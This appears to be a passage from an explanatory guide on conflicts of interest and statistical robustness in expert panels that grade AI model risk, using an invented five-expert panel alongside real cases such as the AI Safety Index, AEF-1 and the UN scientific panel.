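But a witness can have more influence than a voter. If E5 persuades each of the four outsiders to lower P by one grade, P's mean falls to 3.0, below the 3.4 that E5 could achieve by voting. If P passed two tests and failed eight, E5 might persuade them without lying, by describing only the two passes.

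The organiser can reduce this risk by collecting the outsiders' first grades before E5 speaks, which makes any later change visible. The organiser can also ask the company for a list of every test it ran, including those it stopped early. If the company refuses, or a confidentiality agreement keeps E5 from answering, the outsiders should know that before they give their final grades.

The organiser has to choose a remedy before anyone sees the grades. Otherwise, they could keep E5 to make Q rank first or remove E5 to create a tie, and present either decision as a matter of principle.

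### A test for an own-employer effect

The simplest test for an own-employer effect is whether employees grade their own company's models lower, relative to other models, than outsiders do. An employee's gap is their grade for the company's model minus their average grade for the other models. The outsiders' gap is calculated the same way from their average grades, then subtracted from the employee's gap. Statisticians call this method difference in differences. It removes any general strictness or leniency, because grading every model one point higher leaves a panellist's gap unchanged.

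| | Grade for P | Average grade for Q, R and S | Gap | Gap minus the outsiders' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four outsiders | 4.0 | 2.17 | 1.83 | – |
| E5, honest | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | −0.5 |
| E5, small lie | 3 | 2.67 | 0.33 | −1.5 |
| E5, large lie | 1 | 2.67 | −1.67 | −3.5 |

A negative result means the employee is easier on P than the outsiders are. But the honest E5 also gets a negative result, so the organiser needs to know how much the result varies among people with no stake.

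We can find out by comparing each outsider with the other three, as if that outsider were the employee. E3 and E4 each get −1.6, and E1 and E2 each get +1.6. An honest E5, at −0.5, is well within that range, and so is an E5 who tells the small lie. On this panel, we therefore can't detect the smallest lie that gets P out of the safeguards.

Even the large lie's result of −3.5 doesn't prove that E5 lied. If honest panellists' gaps follow a bell curve and vary as much as those of the four outsiders, a result at least that far from zero would occur about one time in ten. E5 may also have a good reason for the low grade, such as having seen P's filters stop every attack. E5 could also lower the result without changing P's grade, by raising a rival's. For example, giving Q a 5 when E5 thought it deserved a 3 would lower the result by about 0.67.

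A convincing test would need many employees from several developers. An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a point would require about 57 employees, and far more outsiders, if the employees' gaps varied as much as the outsiders' do here. Detecting an effect of a full point would require about 14 employees.

With many developers, some effects of inside knowledge would cancel out, because secret tests make some models look safer and others more dangerous. They wouldn't all cancel out if companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Employees would then have reason to grade their own models as riskier than outsiders do, which could hide a real bias toward grading them as safer. People may also join a company because they already think its models are safer.

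An experiment could avoid most of these problems. The organiser would write safety reports on imaginary models and randomly choose which developer's name each one carries. If employees gave a report a lower risk grade when it carried their employer's name, inside knowledge couldn't explain the difference, though general trust in the employer still could. The employees would have little to gain or lose from grading an imaginary model, so the experiment might miss biases that appear only when money is at stake.

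None of this works when experts grade AI risk in general. No risk among the 24 in the Delphi study is specific to one company, and an AI developer's employee may have a stake in all of them. A bias that lowers every rating equally disappears when one rating is subtracted from another. Comparing the employees' average rating with the outsiders' would detect such a bias, but couldn't separate it from differences in knowledge and prior beliefs.

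### Panels that keep employees out

For its 2024 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute chose seven reviewers, mainly academics rather than people from industry, to reduce potential conflicts of interest. The reviewers worked from public material and from a survey in which companies could describe their safety practices. This let the companies provide information without giving them a vote on the grades. A weakness of the survey is that each company decides what to put in its answers and whether to answer at all.

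Academics can have ties to the companies they grade. According to the Institute's list of reviewers, one had been a visiting researcher at Google, whose AI lab was among the companies assessed. A past visit is weak evidence of bias, and a rule strict enough to exclude this reviewer would also exclude many people who know how these companies work. But readers can judge this for themselves only because the Institute published the reviewer's history.

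The European Union has a scientific panel that advises on general-purpose AI and can alert the EU's AI Office to models that pose serious risks. The AI Act requires its members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to declare their interests publicly. A rule like this would keep E5 off the invented panel, whichever company had made the model under discussion. Some inside knowledge can still reach the EU's panel, since the Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers.

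### The dispute over AEF-1

Any rule about conflicts of interest must define what counts as a tie, and the AI Evaluator Forum's definition is disputed. The Forum is a network of outside organisations that evaluate AI systems. The research group Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 is meant for organisations that test models or assess companies, not for panels that grade them, but much of it deals with conflicts of interest too.

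The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and an evaluator's pay must not depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control and disclose potential conflicts.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members are too close to the industry to count as independent. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares this to investors in oil companies paying for the groups that inspect those companies.

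The ties Bak-Coleman describes don't show that any evaluation reached a wrong conclusion. He says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it, not anyone's intentions. He also notes that he relied heavily on AI to build his diagram of the ties, and asks readers to report errors. People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and in December he published a second post about that standard.

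One of Bak-Coleman's main complaints is that an AEF-1 checklist question covers only staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. It misses people who left last month or have a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

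He cites the disclosure section of METR's assessment for the job talks, so METR apparently did tell readers about them. METR has a general policy of reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. But the example supports his point about the checklist, because an evaluator who answered only that question could follow the form and still leave out the job talks. On the invented panel, the same loophole would let E5 resign and grade P as an outsider the next day.

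Another complaint is that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling an evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and he says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. A recusal rule that covers P but leaves E5 free to grade Q has the same gap.

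Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's treatment of family and colleagues, of donors with stakes in AI companies, and of future access. Future access may be the hardest of these to fix. An evaluator who depends on a company to see its next model has a reason to grade the current one leniently, even without a job offer or shares. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and the evaluators who assess them without uniform rules.

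Access also makes an outside assessment worth reading. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. The evaluators would lose some of their best evidence if they refused all access that a company could later withdraw. A law that guaranteed access would remove the pressure on evaluators and let them keep that evidence.

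METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a more flexible test for ties that no checklist anticipates. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and of what the person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would trust the assessment materially less. The test would catch a resignation on Monday and a pending job offer, but METR applies it to its own staff, and people tend to think that they and their colleagues are trustworthy. An organiser could ask someone outside the panel to apply it instead.

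### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who summarise the evidence on AI but give no grades. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's first report contains no declarations of members' interests. The report names the funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues, one of whom served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, say that these omissions aren't evidence of improper influence and that they don't doubt the members' integrity.

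Tucker and colleagues point to three other bodies with stricter practices. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. Members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules for recusal.

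Publishing declarations would take the panel little effort and would let readers check for ties. Recusal is harder to apply because the panel writes about AI in general, so a member who owns shares in an AI company might have to withdraw from nearly every chapter. Tucker and colleagues also ask for balance in the teams of authors, which may help more, since a colleague with different interests can challenge what the member writes.

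The UN panel faces pressure from governments as well as companies. Member states appoint the panel's members, and Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. On a panel that grades individual models, an official from the country where P's developer pays its taxes might have a stake similar to E5's.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the UN report for relying heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, despite its own warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. A panel with no developer employees can rely on developers' evidence in the same way. If the four outsiders know P only from tests that its developer designed, ran and chose to publish, removing E5 does not reduce the developer's influence on their grades.

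## Checking and reporting the result

By mean grade, P ranks first among the four models and is the only one that needs extra safeguards. Before publishing this result, the organiser should check whether it depends on the grades of one or two experts.

### Leaving out one expert at a time

The simplest check is to remove each expert in turn and average the other four's grades.

| Expert left out | P | Q | R | S | Riskiest model |
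|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | P |
| E1 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | Q |
| E2 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | Q |
| E3 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | P |
| E4 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 2.0 | 1.0 | P |
| E5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | P |

P and Q stay far above R and S whichever expert is left out, but the order of P and Q is less certain. If either E1 or E2 is left out, Q overtakes P. Q then reaches the threshold of 4 and P doesn't, so the safeguards move from P to Q. Rankings don't settle the order of P and Q either, because by pairwise majority Q stays first if E1 or E2 is left out but ties with P if any other expert is.

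Leaving out E5, who works for P's developer, changes neither the order nor the safeguards. This doesn't rule out a problem with E5's grades, because the check only tests the effect of leaving a panellist out. If E5 were dishonest, they could have changed both results by grading P lower.

On a large panel, removing one person rarely changes the result, so the organiser has to look for small groups whose removal would. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a fast way to do a similar check on votes in rankings based on the Bradley-Terry model. They tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one. Dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first.

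Those were the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the winner. The method also identifies these votes, so somebody can inspect them. Rankings from MT-bench, another comparison of AI models, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench used expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. That is mildly encouraging for expert panels, but each member of a five-person panel supplies 20% of the data.

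### Resampling the panel

*Resampling*, or bootstrapping, estimates how much the result might have changed if the organiser had recruited different experts. The organiser draws five names at random from the five experts, putting each name back before the next draw, so E1 might appear twice and E4 not at all. The organiser then ranks the models using the drawn experts' grades, and repeats the process thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of a model's ranks is its 95% rank interval.

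With only five experts, we can work out the answer exactly. There are 3,125 equally likely draws, and P beats Q whenever E1 and E2 fill at least two of the five places.

| Model | Rank by mean | 95% rank interval | Draws in which it comes first | Draws in which its mean reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 to 2 | 66% | 59% |
| Q | 2 | 1 to 2 | 34% | 38% |
| R | 3 | 3 to 4 | 0% | 0% |
| S | 4 | 3 to 4 | 0% | 0% |

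R came out riskier than S whichever expert we left out, but S came out riskier in about 6% of the draws, when E4 filled three or more places.

These percentages look more precise than they are. P and Q never fall below second place because all five experts put them in the top two, but a sixth expert might not. Saeri and colleagues required at least ten ratings of a risk before they considered its results stable, and the invented panel wouldn't meet that minimum.

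Resampling also treats the panel as a random selection of experts. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. If worried experts were more likely to accept, nearly every resample would overstate how concerned experts in general are.

The Delphi study used resampling to calculate 95% intervals for each risk's chance of catastrophe. To get rank intervals, an analyst would resample the 272 experts, keep each expert's ratings together, and rank the 24 risks each time. The mean severities of the top four risks differ by only 0.02, so their rank intervals would almost certainly overlap.

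### Measuring disagreement

For grades, the clearest measure of disagreement is the share of the panel that gave each grade. The average distance from the median summarises the spread in one number.

| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Median | Average distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4 | 0.6 |
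| R | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.2 |
| S | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.2 |

P's median of 4 hides a split that a regulator would surely want to know about, since only E5 gave that grade.

For rankings, a common measure is *Kendall's W*, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. Each panellist ranks the items from 1 (the riskiest) downwards, and the organiser adds up the ranks each item receives. If the panellists agree, the totals are far apart. With *m* panellists and *n* items,

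*W* = 12*D* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total and the average total. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if all the totals are equal.

The totals for P, Q, R and S are 8, 7, 16 and 19, and their average is 12.5. *D* is therefore 20.25 + 30.25 + 12.25 + 42.25 = 105, and *W* is (12 × 105) / (25 × 60) = 0.84.

This high *W* comes almost entirely from the experts agreeing that P and Q are riskier than R and S. For P and Q alone, *W* is only 0.04. An organiser who reports *W* should therefore also report how many experts ranked P above Q. The formula works only if every expert ranks every item, so it doesn't suit the Delphi study, whose experts did not all rate the same risks.

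### The Delphi study's consensus rule

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. This rule is a compromise, because they thought it too strict to expect 90% of experts to choose the same point but too lenient to accept an even split across three points.

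P's grades show why the second condition matters. All five are within one point of the median, so P easily meets the first condition, but it fails the second because only 20% of them equal the median. Q also fails, with 40%, while R and S pass, with 80% each.

The study states its consensus rule inconsistently, however. The methods section requires more than 60% of answers on the median, while a supplement requires more than 50%. The captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90% condition, which P would meet. The article doesn't show which version produced the marks, but Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can recount the answers.

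They didn't apply a consensus rule to severity, because each expert divided 100 points among the five levels instead of choosing one. They reported the average distribution, which can conceal disagreement. The average chance of catastrophe is 20% if every expert says 20%, but also if a fifth of them say 100% and the rest say 0%.

The 95% intervals don't show the disagreement either. For dangerous capabilities, the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This shows how precisely the study measured the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. If all 120 experts in that field answered, an interval this wide implies that their individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Some must then have put the chance above 50%, and many probably put it at only a few per cent.

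Reporting what the panellists disagree about also helps. Saeri and colleagues suggest that disagreements about who is vulnerable are mostly factual, so better evidence could resolve them, while disagreements about who is responsible depend largely on values. On the invented panel, a new safety test might bring E1 and E3 closer if they disagree about what P can do, but not if they disagree about how much harm deserves a 5.

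### Near-ties in the AI Safety Index

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, which averages reviewers' letter grades, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. Seven reviewers each graded six domains, so each score combines 42 grades. If these count equally, changing one grade from an F to a D- raises a company's score by 0.7 ÷ 42, or about 0.017, which is more than the gap between the two scores. At least one reviewer must have given Alibaba Cloud an F for Existential Safety, because its average there is below a D-, and changing that F to a D- would probably have put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

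The reviewers also had different evidence about the two companies. Axios reported that several companies had not answered the survey, including Alibaba Cloud but not Z.ai. In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, taking part in the survey was one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. Any real difference between the two scores could therefore partly reflect whether each company answered the survey.

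To test a gap between two companies, an analyst would subtract one company's score from the other's for each reviewer and look at the spread of the seven differences. Subtracting cancels out a reviewer's tendency to grade everyone harshly. A gap of 0.01 would be statistically clear only if the seven differences were almost identical, which is hardly possible with letter grades. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be clear only if the differences had a standard deviation below about 0.4. Outsiders can't do this test because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

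Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Four one-step changes among the 42 grades could produce that drop. Two of the eight reviewers the Future of Life Institute listed in December had also left by July, and one new reviewer had joined. If the two who left had graded OpenAI half a point higher than everyone else, the change of panel alone would have lowered its score by about 0.125. The number of indicators also rose from 35 to 37. The Institute could remove the effect of the panel change by comparing only the grades of the six reviewers who served both times.

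### What confidentiality protects

The Index's reviewers are volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute, and a researcher may want a company to grant access to its models or hire their students. If the Institute published each reviewer's grades, some reviewers might grade more generously or refuse to take part. The remaining panel might consist mainly of people who don't mind offending the companies, and they may not be the best judges. It's hard to know how much more candid confidentiality makes the reviewers, because nobody can see which grades they would have given in public.

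Confidentiality also stops readers from checking whether a conflict of interest affected the result. The Institute publishes the reviewers' names and jobs, so readers can find out that a reviewer campaigns for AI regulation, but not whether that reviewer graded more harshly than the others or whether the companies' ranking would change without those grades.

Publishing several averages of the same grades can accidentally reveal an individual grade. Suppose the organiser of the invented panel promises E5 confidentiality, then publishes P's mean with and without E5's grade. Both means are 4.0, so E5's grade must be 5 × 4.0 − 4 × 4.0 = 4. An organiser who plans to report the result without a conflicted panellist should get that panellist's consent before the panellist grades anything.

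A good compromise for the Index would be to give the grades to an outside statistician who agrees to keep them secret. The statistician could run the checks and publish only conclusions, such as "Anthropic stays first whichever reviewer we leave out". Readers would have to trust one more person, but they would learn whether the order is firm without learning who gave which grade.

### What the Delphi data reveal about employers

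The Delphi study publishes its experts' answers without their names. Readers can use the data to study disagreement and resample the panel, which the Index doesn't allow. Many panellists are listed as authors or in the acknowledgements, so readers can look up where they work, but they can't match a named expert to a set of answers to check for bias.

The article reports how many experts worked for each type of organisation, but doesn't identify the employer behind any answer. Of the 227 experts in this breakdown, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at a "frontier AI company". The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of the kinds of experts on the panel, but doesn't mention employees of frontier developers.

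Saeri and colleagues don't say in the article whether the data files link each expert's answers to a type of employer. Even if the files do, nine people are too few for a useful comparison. If all nine rated dangerous capabilities and individual estimates vary as much as the interval implies, a comparison with the other experts would reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more. That is larger than the panel's average estimate of 21.5%.

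More detail about employers would help, but it could reveal who the individual experts are. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and if just one of them worked for a frontier developer, a colleague might recognise that person's answers from the employer label alone.

### What a report should state

Readers need to know what the panellists saw between rounds. In the Delphi study, the later surveys came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged without reconsidering it. The experts also saw AI-generated summaries of each other's comments above the comments themselves, and a summary can give some arguments more prominence than others. Publishing the first-round grades as well as the final ones lets readers see how much the panel's grades changed.

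A report on a panel like the invented one should state:

- the exact question, period, scenario and definition of each grade
- how the organiser chose the panellists, how many people declined, and what ties the panellists have to developers
- what evidence the panel had about each model, and which developers refused to provide any
- the rules for combining grades, breaking ties and handling conflicts, and when the organiser fixed them
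- how many panellists gave each grade to each model, in the first round and the last
- whether the order or the safeguards change when any one panellist is left out, and each model's rank interval
- the result without panellists who have a conflict of interest, if they have agreed to its publication
- who besides the organiser has checked the individual grades
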